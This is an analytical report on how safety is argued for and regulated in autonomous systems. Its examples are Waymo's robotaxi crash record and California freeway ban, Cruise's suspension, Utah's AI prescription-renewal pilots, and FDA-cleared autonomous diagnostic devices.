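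When the board approves a release, it can limit the weather and roads in which the release may drive, the number of miles the fleet may cover, and the speed of the rollout. Restricting the operating scope in this way is sound because total harm depends on exposure as well as on the quality of the driving.

The committee and the board combine the twelve results by judgement because, according to Favarò and colleagues, nobody can yet calculate a single total for risks of such different kinds. No criterion automatically outranks the rest, although single events have blocked a release or restricted one already in service.

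The paper gives no numerical targets. It leaves minimum benchmarks for industry and regulators to agree on once they have settled which measures to use. Waymo has therefore published a list of the things for which it has thresholds, but not the thresholds. A road worker could not learn from the paper, for example, how many closed lanes the board would let the fleet enter per million miles.

### What the auditors checked

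In November 2025 Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had completed two audits. By Waymo's account, one examined how Waymo manages its safety case programme. The auditors reviewed the policies for writing claims, finding evidence and maintaining the case, and interviewed staff to see whether they applied these policies consistently. They found that the programme followed a best practice on safety case assessment from AVSC, an industry consortium, and met ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases.

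The other audit covered remote assistance. TÜV SÜD spent several days on site, looked at training and working practices, and found that both followed AVSC's best practice on the uses of remote assistance.

Both audits examined procedures. For the hospital linen cart in the previous section, an audit like the first would confirm that the maker keeps a hazard log, that somebody reviews it and that each claim cites evidence. It would not establish that the scanner detects a person three metres away. A company can follow a good procedure and still reach a false conclusion if its test scenarios leave something out.

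The audits also came in the same month that Waymo opened its public freeway service, before many later changes to the software. They are evidence that Waymo's safety organisation is disciplined, and they make it less likely that its safety case is a paper exercise like Nimrod's, but they don't indicate whether the cars recognise traffic cones at 65 miles an hour.

### The crash record and its benchmark

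By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a driver. The company calculates that they were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company also claims a 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes.

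Waymo's own researchers do this analysis. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) describe the method in an earlier instalment, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They count the crashes that Waymo must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. For human drivers, they divide police-reported crashes by estimated mileage in the same areas. They leave out freeways and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. They also raise the human crash rate, because people don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police.

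That last adjustment favours Waymo, but Waymo's injury crash rate would still be lower than the human rate without it. If 32 per cent of human injury crashes go unreported, the correction multiplies the human rate by about 1.47. Assuming the latest figure includes the same correction, removing it would shrink the reduction from 82 per cent to about 74 per cent.

Insurance data show a similar pattern. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those of human drivers and found 92 per cent fewer claims for bodily injury. The study is not fully independent because Waymo staff co-wrote it, but insurance claims do not depend on police reports. Together, these results make it hard to believe that the cars injure people more often than human drivers do on city streets.

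Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and a frequent critic of the industry, has long argued that driverless taxis have not driven enough miles to show whether they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the national death rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 270 million miles. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have about one chance in five of recording no more than one death over that distance. Even with no deaths, 270 million miles would be just short of the 275 million that the 3/*n* rule requires.

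The formula also doesn't account for several complications in the record. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. Whether such a death counts against the fleet depends on the purpose of the comparison. The national rate includes country roads and freeways, so it is a poor benchmark for city driving. Waymo has also replaced its software many times, so no single version has driven close to 270 million miles.

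### Roadworks, recalls and the ban

On 18 May 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo paused freeway rides that month in several cities, including San Francisco and Los Angeles, to improve how its cars respond to construction zones.

In June Waymo recalled almost its whole fleet. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that cars had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. The federal filing described more than a dozen such entries, according to Potter. This kind of recall does not require taking cars to a garage, since the manufacturer can report the defect to NHTSA and fix it by changing the software. Waymo resumed freeway rides later in the year.

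The entries then resumed. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, draws on a later recall report that lists at least eight entries between 1 October and 6 November. They involved both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system, which suggests that the cause was not specific to one set of sensors. On 6 November, Waymo updated the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. A few days later, three cars entered freeway lanes that road crews had closed with cones.

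Sources disagree on the date of that last incident. Potter says three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, before the update. KQED places the Burlingame entry in the following week, which agrees with the recall report. The later date is more likely to be right and, if so, the new software failed within days.

In early November another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Footage showed an officer swerving in front of it to make it slow down.

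On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It found that their freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety", citing repeated entries into zones where people were working. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the department's complaint that the Burlingame entry happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covers both the deployment permit and the driverless testing permit.

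The order became public on 17 November, and Waymo said it had stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five affected areas as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The company pointed out that nobody had been hurt and no collision had occurred. It continued to carry passengers on surface streets and to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

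On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that they covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. At the end of November one of them still had no remedy.

To return, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Under California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's rules for commercial service, the company submits data describing how it has dealt with the problem, and the department must lift the restriction once it is satisfied. Waymo may also ask for a hearing, which the department must hold within 21 days, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The DMV has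 set no timetable, and neither side had announced a return by early December.

The same rules also allow the DMV to immediately suspend a permit for any vehicles with an open federal recall of their driving system. Waymo's recalls covered every car it had, so the DMV could have suspended the permit for all of them, including those on city streets. It kept to the freeway restriction, which matched the known hazard much more closely.

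### Safe on average, dangerous at the cones

Waymo's crash figures and the DMV's finding can both be correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet drives 10 million miles a month, and that human drivers would have 40 injury crashes over the same distance on the same roads. With 82 per cent fewer, the fleet has 7.2. If its cars also enter ten closed lanes a month, and each entry has a 1 per cent chance of injuring a worker, the expected total rises to 7.3 and the reduction falls to 81.75 per cent. That change would be too small to detect statistically, but the fleet would injure a road worker about every ten months.

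One response is that the fleet's average safety record should decide whether to restrict it. If the fleet prevents more than 30 injury crashes a month, a restriction that sends some passengers back to human drivers may do more harm than the hazard it removes. Humans also drive into roadworks. A fair comparison would require knowing how often they do so per freeway mile, but police crash records cannot show this because they seldom include cases where a driver enters roadworks without crashing.

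Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that a safe vehicle must not only reduce net harm but also avoid negligent driving and avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people. Waymo's entries into freeway closures fit this argument well. Passengers and other motorists get most of the benefit of a lower crash rate, while the extra risk falls on road crews working behind cones. The cars also share faults, so several can make a mistake that an inattentive human driver might make alone. Near Burlingame, three Waymos entered a closure.

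A simpler reason for siding with the DMV is that Waymo could keep nearly all the safety benefit by operating on city streets while its cars stayed off freeways. Under the ALARP test, a good average did not justify forgoing a precaution that required only a modest sacrifice. Waymo's own framework supports the same conclusion. Favarò and colleagues cite a draft standard that calls for explicit acceptance criteria for each known source of harm, and closed lanes were a known source of harm from May onwards.

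The safety case may have failed, or monitoring and recall may have worked as Waymo intends. Waymo says confidence in safety grows during use, and no developer could list every arrangement of cones and barriers in advance. On that view, events that spring went roughly to plan. Cars made a mistake in service, and the company noticed, withdrew them from freeways, changed the software and told the federal regulator. People in those construction zones were exposed to a hazard that testing should have found, but the company responded quickly.

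Waymo's conduct in the autumn is much harder to defend. When it resumed freeway rides, someone at the company must have judged that the cars could now recognise a closed lane. Eight entries into closed lanes in just over five weeks were defeaters for that claim. The field safety criterion in Waymo's written method anticipates this kind of failure and allows for partial suspension of the service, but Waymo updated the software and kept driving until the state intervened.

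How bad a failure this was depends on facts that only Waymo has. If its staff knew about each entry as it happened, they misjudged the risk, and if they found several later by searching the logs, the monitoring was too slow. Waymo publishes no targets, so nobody outside the company can tell whether eight entries exceeded its own limit, though with a published limit they could have known weeks earlier.

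The repair is probably difficult because meeting one criterion can make it harder to meet another. A car that brakes for every stray cone will enter fewer closed lanes, but it will also stop unnecessarily in fast traffic, which is a hazard under the impeded-progress criterion. Evidence that the cars now avoid closures would therefore be incomplete without evidence about how often they stop for no reason.

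Remote assistance offers limited protection here because the car must detect something unusual before it escalates to a human agent. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one would not detect a reason to escalate. When a Waymo car does contact an agent, the agent supplies information or suggests what to do, but the car remains in control, and Waymo stresses that the system does not rely solely on the agent's answer.

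### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

All of the DMV's decisions about Waymo depended on knowing what the cars had done. Three years earlier, another company had not given the department that information about its own cars.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. It then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over to the kerb, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet.

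The next day Cruise staff met officials and played a video of the crash. The DMV said that it saw only the part up to the first stop, that nobody mentioned the dragging, and that it received the full footage ten days later. A law firm that investigated for Cruise found that staff had meant to rely on the video instead of explaining the crash themselves, but that poor internet connections had interrupted it. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits because the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. According to California State Assembly material, Cruise lost its permits for commercial service and for testing without a driver. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business at the end of 2024.

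A safety case should cover this hazard. Pulling over after a minor collision is sensible, but it is disastrous when someone is under the car, so the developers needed to ask how the system would know the difference. An engineering fault alone might have led only to a recall and a restricted permit, as Waymo's did. But Cruise's disclosure was incomplete, so the regulator could no longer rely on anything else the company told it, and a safety case consists almost entirely of what a company tells its assessor.

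### Whether the law requires a safety case

California now requires an applicant for a deployment permit to submit a comprehensive description of its safety case and the supporting evidence. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the current rules on 28 April. The description must cover malfunctions, the limits of the intended design, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and operations. The DMV may consult outside experts, and it approves the application if it is satisfied that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk.

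Applicants for ordinary cars must also test for at least 50,000 miles on public roads. That distance proves little by itself. By the 3/*n* rule, 50,000 miles without a crash are compatible with a crash rate as high as one every 16,700 miles, or about one every fifteen months for a typical American motorist. Most of the argument that the cars are safe therefore has to come from the safety case.

California's DMV also requires an updated safety case before a company extends its service to a new type of road, a new area or a new model of vehicle, or raises the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. It doesn't require one for new software, so a company could replace the program that recognises roadworks without submitting a revised safety case, as long as the permit's other terms stayed the same. The rule on lifting a restriction requires only data on how the company has corrected the problem,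 not a safety case. The DMV could still demand more before it lets Waymo back onto freeways, and it would have good reason to, because one round of corrective action has already failed.

Routine reports to the department have a related gap. Companies must report collisions, immobilised vehicles, certain system failures and mileage, but these categories don't cover a car that enters a closed lane and harms nobody. The department may learn of such an entry from a federal defect report, a complaint, or a notice of noncompliance, which police have been able to issue to driverless-car companies since July 2026. It can then demand details. Inside Global Tech notes that robotaxi companies must also meet the California Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements, which the new rules don't change.

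American federal law has traditionally not required companies to argue in advance that their software drives safely. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet technical standards, and NHTSA intervenes afterwards through crash reports, investigations and recalls. In 2021 Waymo proposed such a requirement, asking the federal government to start by having manufacturers certify their own safety cases. Every company would then have to make the argument, with no assessor able to reject it.

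Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government decides whether to authorise a self-driving vehicle before it reaches the road. The government may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally, and must publish safety principles that aim for at least the standard of "careful and competent human drivers". The Act leaves the detailed requirements to regulations and does not itself prescribe a safety case, although the Law Commissions, whose report led to the Act, had recommended one.

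The British standard, that of a careful and competent driver, is stricter than a comparison with the average motorist, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A driver who steers into a coned-off lane is not being careful and competent, even if they rarely crash. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to give false safety information or to withhold it, so in a case like Cruise's, a British regulator could seek a prosecution as well as withdraw the authorisation.

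## Prescribing by AI under a Utah waiver

California issues permits for driverless taxis, but Utah has no equivalent licence for software that prescribes drugs. Instead, the state has promised a company called Doctronic that it will not enforce certain licensing rules while the company's AI renews prescriptions. Several language-model agents interview the patient and work out whether the drug should continue. Doctors are meant to check these decisions less closely as evidence builds up, but in about August 2026 they were still approving every renewal.

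### What the state waives and what it keeps

Utah runs a regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator relaxes named rules for a supervised, time-limited trial. It is administered by the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024. Under Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), a company must show that it has the expertise and money to run a trial and can monitor the risks, and that the potential benefits to consumers "may outweigh" those risks. The agency that enforces a rule must also agree to relax it. The Office must audit the company regularly and can end the trial at any time. A trial lasts up to 12 months, with at most two extensions of a year each.

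Doctronic signed its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's Division of Professional Licensing in October 2025, and the service started in December, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). The Office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the signed version, despite its title. In it, the Division agrees not to take action for unlicensed practice when the AI authorises a prescription renewal. It also agrees not to discipline a Doctronic doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the AI, as long as the doctor had no direct contact with the patient or another provider.

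Everything else stays in force, including federal law and the rules on privacy and disclosure. An injured patient can still sue.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy stresses in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that every prescription is issued under a human doctor's licence and that the licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with the agreement, in which the Division has promised not to enforce the conduct rules against a doctor for relying on the AI. A doctor is again responsible for signing each prescription, but still largely does not have to answer to a disciplinary board for that reliance.

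Doctronic's terms of service also weakened the patient's right to sue. When the Office reviewed them in May for its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), it found a clause stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and a cap on damages of $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. It proposed deleting the clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The Office now forbids companies in the programme to disclaim liability broadly, and they must carry malpractice cover for AI or insure themselves. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford who sits on the state's advisory group, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not yet settled whether the company bears the responsibility a prescribing doctor would.

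### One renewal from start to finish

Suppose that a patient in rural Utah has run out of lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug on Doctronic's list. Under the agreement, the renewal goes as follows:

1. The patient opens an account, and Doctronic discloses that they are dealing with generative AI, how it will use their data and where they can complain.
2. An outside company verifies the patient's identity.
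3. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches.
4. The system queries Surescripts, a network with records of prescriptions that pharmacies have filled. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it escalates the case to a doctor with a Utah licence.
5. The AI asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests.
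6. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case.
7. The pharmacist receives a renewal with a label showing that it came from an AI, and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

The patient can ask for a human at any point. A language model reviews every conversation for errors. The AI may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and it may renew only drugs on a list of about 190.

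Most of the clinical judgement happens at step five, where the AI depends heavily on what the patient tells it. A patient whose kidneys have begun to fail may feel well and answer every question honestly without revealing the problem. The fill records at step four would not reveal it either, because they show which drugs the patient collected but not test results.

### The three phases

In phase one, a doctor reviews every decision for the first 250 patients before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, which covers the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards. In phase three, they review a sample of 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

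The signed agreement requires doctors to check every case in phase two. State officials also wrote in April, in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), that phase two requires a clinician's review soon after each prescription and that random sampling begins in phase three. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says that doctors check only 10 per cent of cases in phase two, but that figure probably belongs to phase three.

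Reviewing a renewal before it is issued can stop a bad one, but a retrospective review may come after the patient has taken the tablets, so it mainly helps prevent the same mistake with later patients. In phase three, a mistake that affects one renewal in 500 could go unnoticed for months.

The state has since tightened the requirements for phase two. The original rule counted all patients together, whatever drugs they took, so after 250 renewals of hay fever tablets, the AI could have been allowed to renew blood thinners without prior review. Now each group of medicines moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and only with the Office's approval.

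Seven months after the January announcement, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one. The Office's October guidance describes the new threshold but does not name any group of medicines that has passed it. The agreement's first term also ended in October, and the Office had said that any continuation would need a new decision.

### What the agreement figures measure

In May 2026 the state released results from the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and escalated the other 28 per cent, sometimes because the patient needed new laboratory work. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. Doctors judged 69 per cent of the escalations appropriate and 31 per cent overly cautious.

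Those percentages would mean the following for 1,000 requests, assuming that a doctor who called an escalation overly cautious would have renewed the drug.

| | Doctor content to renew | Doctor wants to look further | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI escalates | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

The AI agreed with doctors on 655 of 720 requests, the published 91 per cent. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that approved every request unread would have agreed with them 74 per cent of the time. The requests that doctors wanted to look into further matter more for safety. There were 258 of these, and the AI had escalated 193, or 75 per cent. Without prior review, the other 65 would have gone straight to a pharmacy.

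Most of those 65 renewals were probably harmless. The Office reports that Doctronic used a published risk scale to rate its early disagreements, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate". A doctor may ask for a recent blood test without thinking the drug is dangerous.

Fierce Healthcare adds that a second doctor reviewed the cases in which the first wanted more information. At least one of the two doctors approved 97 per cent of the renewals the AI recommended. If one approval is enough, the AI would have wrongly recommended about 22 renewals in 1,000 requests instead of 65.

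However, a second doctor apparently reviewed only the cases in which the first disagreed with the AI, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. Out of every 100 recommended renewals, the first doctor questioned 9, and the second approved about 6 of those. If the two doctors are interchangeable, a second doctor reviewing every renewal would also have questioned about 6 of the 91 that the first approved, so both would have approved only roughly 85 per cent.

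The same estimate offers some support for the state. Two doctors would have agreed with each other on about 88 of 100 renewals, with both approving 85 and both questioning 3. Renewing a prescription involves judgement, so no system could satisfy every doctor. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, similarly says that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other.

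Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If the AI had recommended 100 renewals, a result of 91 per cent would be consistent with a true rate from about 84 to 95 per cent. With 1,000 renewals, the range would be about 89 to 93 per cent.

The biggest weakness, which a larger sample would not fix, is that Doctronic's own doctors judged whether each renewal was appropriate using information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgets to mention a hospital stay and the AI doesn't ask, the doctor and the AI will both approve the renewal without knowing about the stay, and the case will count as an agreement.

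The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, told the licensing board in June that agreement rates do not by themselves show that the system is safe for independent use. It wants independent studies of whether the AI misses clinically significant problems. It also warns of automation bias, in which clinicians trust a computer's recommendation too readily. Doctronic could measure this bias by slipping deliberately wrong renewals into its doctors' queue and counting how many they catch. Outside doctors could find out what the AI fails to ask by interviewing a random sample of patients from scratch, using their health records and recent test results, before seeing the AI's decision.

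The figures will also stop applying if Doctronic changes the system. Adam Oskowitz, one of its chief executives, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests, given how many escalations were overly cautious. The state says it welcomes overcaution in a new system and isn't in a hurry to reduce it. Loosening the threshold would avoid some of the 87 needless escalations, but the system would probably miss more of the 258 cases that a doctor would want to examine. Only a new round of review could show how many.

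### What 250 uneventful patients can prove

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state's public page on it, stated that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. If 250 patients had no such incident, the 3/*n* rule means the rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent. Another 1,000 patients without one in phase two would lower that bound to 0.24 per cent.

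Even these bounds provide little evidence about the AI by itself. A doctor approves every renewal in phase one, so a clean record would reflect the combined performance of the doctor and the AI. To judge the AI alone, the state would need to count its dangerous recommendations, including those that a doctor stopped.

The rule also depends on somebody noticing each failure. Harm from a long-term drug can take months to appear, and the agreement requires Doctronic to report only the adverse outcomes it becomes aware of. A patient who bleeds internally after renewing a blood thinner will go to a hospital, which may never learn that an AI renewed the drug.

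The 250 cooperative patients provide no evidence about deliberate misuse. An outside team tested the system by attacking it and found potential vulnerabilities. The Office concluded that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users and that hard stops prevent the AI from dispensing controlled substances without authorisation. That is a reasonable basis for continuing while a doctor reads every renewal, but it would be a weaker one for phase two, when a renewal obtained by manipulation could go directly to a pharmacist.

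### The licensing board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by eleven of its fourteen members. They said they had heard about the agreement only once the system was live. They also argued that each refill needs a clinical reassessment, because the dose may need adjusting and new side effects or drug interactions may have appeared. They warned that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, supported the request in May and argued that a clinician must meaningfully review each patient's circumstances.

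The state refused the next day. It replied that the programme already met the standard of care because a doctor was reviewing every renewal, and that practising medical specialists had examined the plan before launch. It also reminded the board of its advisory role.

The two letters largely address different phases. The state's reply defends phase one well, in which the AI collects thorough patient information and makes a recommendation. But the board objected to refills without a doctor's assessment, which phases two and three would allow. If the state is right that phase one is safe because doctors review everything, its safety does not justify removing that review.

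The board was also right that its advice was worth seeking. Clinical experts had screened Doctronic's drug list before launch and removed several riskier medicines, but they kept flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards then publicly raised concerns about drugs of this kind, and the Office recommended removing flecainide. Doctronic's list no longer includes flecainide or the painkiller butalbital. The board now has an AI working group that meets regularly with the Office and sees new proposals before they are approved.

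### The health records that the AI does not see

Critics also objected that Doctronic renews prescriptions without seeing the patient's full health record. The Office acknowledged in its May memorandum that pharmacy records lack laboratory results, blood-pressure readings, new diagnoses and hospital discharge notes, and that this information matters most in chronic disease, which Doctronic's patients have.

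The Office considered making no change, or requiring Doctronic either to obtain the record or to give the patient a free video appointment with a doctor. It decided instead to have Doctronic recommend these steps and record the reason when a patient declined.

Its best argument is that ordinary care often falls short of the strict option too. Doctors covering for colleagues work through refill requests without looking closely at recent tests, telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never met, and Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without asking a doctor. A patient who can't get an appointment may stop taking a drug they need. The memorandum cites an estimate linking failure to take medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 American deaths a year. But the Office does not yet have robust evidence that the pilot improves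 matters.

The memorandum's case against the strict option is less convincing. It warns that a requirement would shut out people without a regular doctor, who make up 22 per cent of Utah adults by one estimate. But these patients could take the free appointment, so the rule would exclude only those who refused both. The appointments would cost Doctronic money, but under the ALARP test the company would have to show that the cost was out of proportion to the risk.

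The Office also argues that records would add little because the drug list already leaves out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. A few pages later, it proposes that Doctronic should have current laboratory values on file before renewing three blood thinners that were on the list (apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel), and a blood test before renewing chlorthalidone, a diuretic that was also on it.

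These extra safeguards are nonetheless the best part of the memorandum. For the blood thinners, the AI would have to ask about signs of bleeding and escalate if the patient reported any. The first renewal would last only 30 days, and the patient would have to see a doctor at around day 90. Patients on long-term prednisone, a steroid, would need a visit by day 60. In effect, the Office rejected the strict option for the whole list but then applied even stricter rules to the drugs most likely to cause harm.

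### The unsettled federal position

Utah can waive only its own rules. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that federal law also technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. The Office says that its pilots do not change the FDA's authority over medical software, and the agreement makes Doctronic responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs.

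The pilot therefore depends partly on federal regulators holding back, which a new FDA commissioner could change. Doctronic also does not have to convince a federal assessor that its evidence is adequate before patients use the system, as it would if it sought clearance for the system as a medical device. The state's officials and advisers are the only outside check before launch.

### A stricter agreement for acne, and another for refills

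*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Utah approved Nolla Health's AI to issue initial prescriptions for acne. The AI assesses the patient's skin and chooses a treatment, so it makes more of the medical decision than Doctronic's AI does. The possible harm is smaller because Nolla's AI may prescribe only creams and other treatments for the skin. The rules exclude patients under 18, severe cases, and anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding.

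The staging resembles Doctronic's, but the Office has specified it much more tightly.

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Review before issue | One doctor | Two independent doctors, who must both approve |
| Condition for moving on | 250 prescriptions in a medicine group and state approval; no published agreement threshold | At least 95 per cent agreement and no missed hard stops over hundreds of cases |
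| Next stage | Retrospective review of every decision | Weekly retrospective review |
| Final stage | Monthly review of 5–10 per cent | Monthly review of at least 10 per cent, and of every adverse event or disagreement |
| After a serious adverse event | The company must report it | Report within 24 hours; all prescriptions return to prior review |

Having two doctors read every case removes the bias in Doctronic's second readings. How strict Nolla's 95 per cent threshold is depends on how it is defined. Doctronic would fail it if only the first doctor's verdict counted (91 per cent) and pass if either doctor's approval were enough (97 per cent). The threshold is demanding if it requires both doctors to agree with the AI.

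A hard stop is a rule that blocks a prescription, such as the exclusion for pregnancy. The requirement of no missed hard stops is a strong test only if many patients should trigger one. If only 10 patients in 300 should have, and the AI caught all 10, the 95 per cent upper bound on its miss rate would still be 26 per cent. Nolla could make the test much more informative by adding simulated patients who each meet an exclusion.

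August AI, which joined the programme in the same round, has a narrower role. Like Doctronic, it can refill only what a licensed clinician has already prescribed, and a doctor reviews each refill until the company meets its benchmarks. A third company, Legion Health, runs a refill pilot for psychiatric drugs. The approved lists in these pilots range from about 20 to about 200 drugs. A short list makes it easier to gather enough cases for each drug, which is reason enough to start with one rather than with Doctronic's 190.

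*Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the new pilots could eventually provide care without human review. Utah announced outside evaluators along with the pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). According to the Office, independent auditors and academic health organisations will examine decision logs and stress-test the safeguards, so the state will no longer have to rely on unverified figures from the developers.

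### How much of a safety case Utah has

The agreements include several parts of a safety case. They define the operating scope down to the individual drug and set out escalation rules, staged release, monthly reports and a power to stop the trial immediately. Utah can end Doctronic's trial without giving a reason, whereas California's DMV had to build up evidence before it could restrict Waymo.

The top-level claim is harder to find. In its proposal, Doctronic promises "clinical equivalency" with traditional care. That would be a reasonable claim if the error rate of traditional renewals were known, but nobody has measured it, so nobody can show that the AI matches it. The Office concedes that national data on how carefully clinicians review each renewal are limited. Reviewing a sample of ordinary renewals from Utah clinics in the same way as the AI's would be a fairly inexpensive way to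 start measuring the baseline.

Doctronic's agreement also lacks acceptance criteria. It requires the company to track measures including how often the AI agrees with doctors, its approval rate and the time taken to renew a prescription, but sets no threshold for any of them. A high approval rate and a short wait suggest that the service is convenient, but a careless service would also have both.

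The evidence before launch came largely from tasks other than renewing prescriptions. Doctronic's proposal cites its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of cases. Urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, whereas a renewal depends on whether anything has changed in a patient who may feel fine, so the study doesn't show how well the AI handles renewals.

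The most serious gap is that the agreement does not require Doctronic to return to prior review after a major change to the AI, even though it expects the company to feed clinical outcomes back into training and revise its safety settings regularly. A medicine group could qualify for phase two with one version of the AI and go through it with another. In *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), published in *JAMA Health Forum*, Mello credits the pilot with meaningful safeguards but warns of "scope creep", in which vendors substantially alter a tool after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic already hopes to add more drugs, possibly including injectable ones for diabetes, and in its slides the state asked the licensing board for help with about 40 new proposals.

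## Medical devices cleared to act without a clinician

Doctronic's prescribing AI has no federal clearance, but the FDA has allowed two other products to act without a clinician approving each case. IDx-DR, authorised in 2018, diagnoses an eye disease from photographs. UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, adjusts insulin doses through conversations with patients. Each product's task is narrow enough for a regulator to examine before release.

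### Four photographs and two possible results

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes. Treatment works best when doctors find the damage early, but fewer than half of American patients with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should. IDx-DR moves the examination from the specialist's office to the primary care clinic.

To use IDx-DR, a staff member takes two photographs of each eye with a specified camera. One algorithm checks that the pictures are good enough, and others look for signs of disease such as bleeding and fatty deposits. A final algorithm combines their findings into one of two results: more than mild retinopathy, with a referral to an eye specialist, or negative, with another screening in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018). No clinician has to look at the images, so IDx-DR is an autonomous decision system,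 but it isn't agentic because it answers a single question and takes no further steps. The FDA (2018) authorised it only for adults with diabetes not previously diagnosed with retinopathy, and warned that patients should not rely on it to detect any other disease.

The main evidence comes from *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). The trial enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites, where staff with no previous experience of photographing eyes took the photographs after four hours of training. The maker, IDx, funded the trial, but an outside company locked the software beforehand and kept the results from IDx until the end.

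For the reference standard, certified photographers took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes and scanned the retina. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin then graded the photographs by majority vote, without seeing the software's results. The comparison was demanding because the readers had better pictures than the software did.

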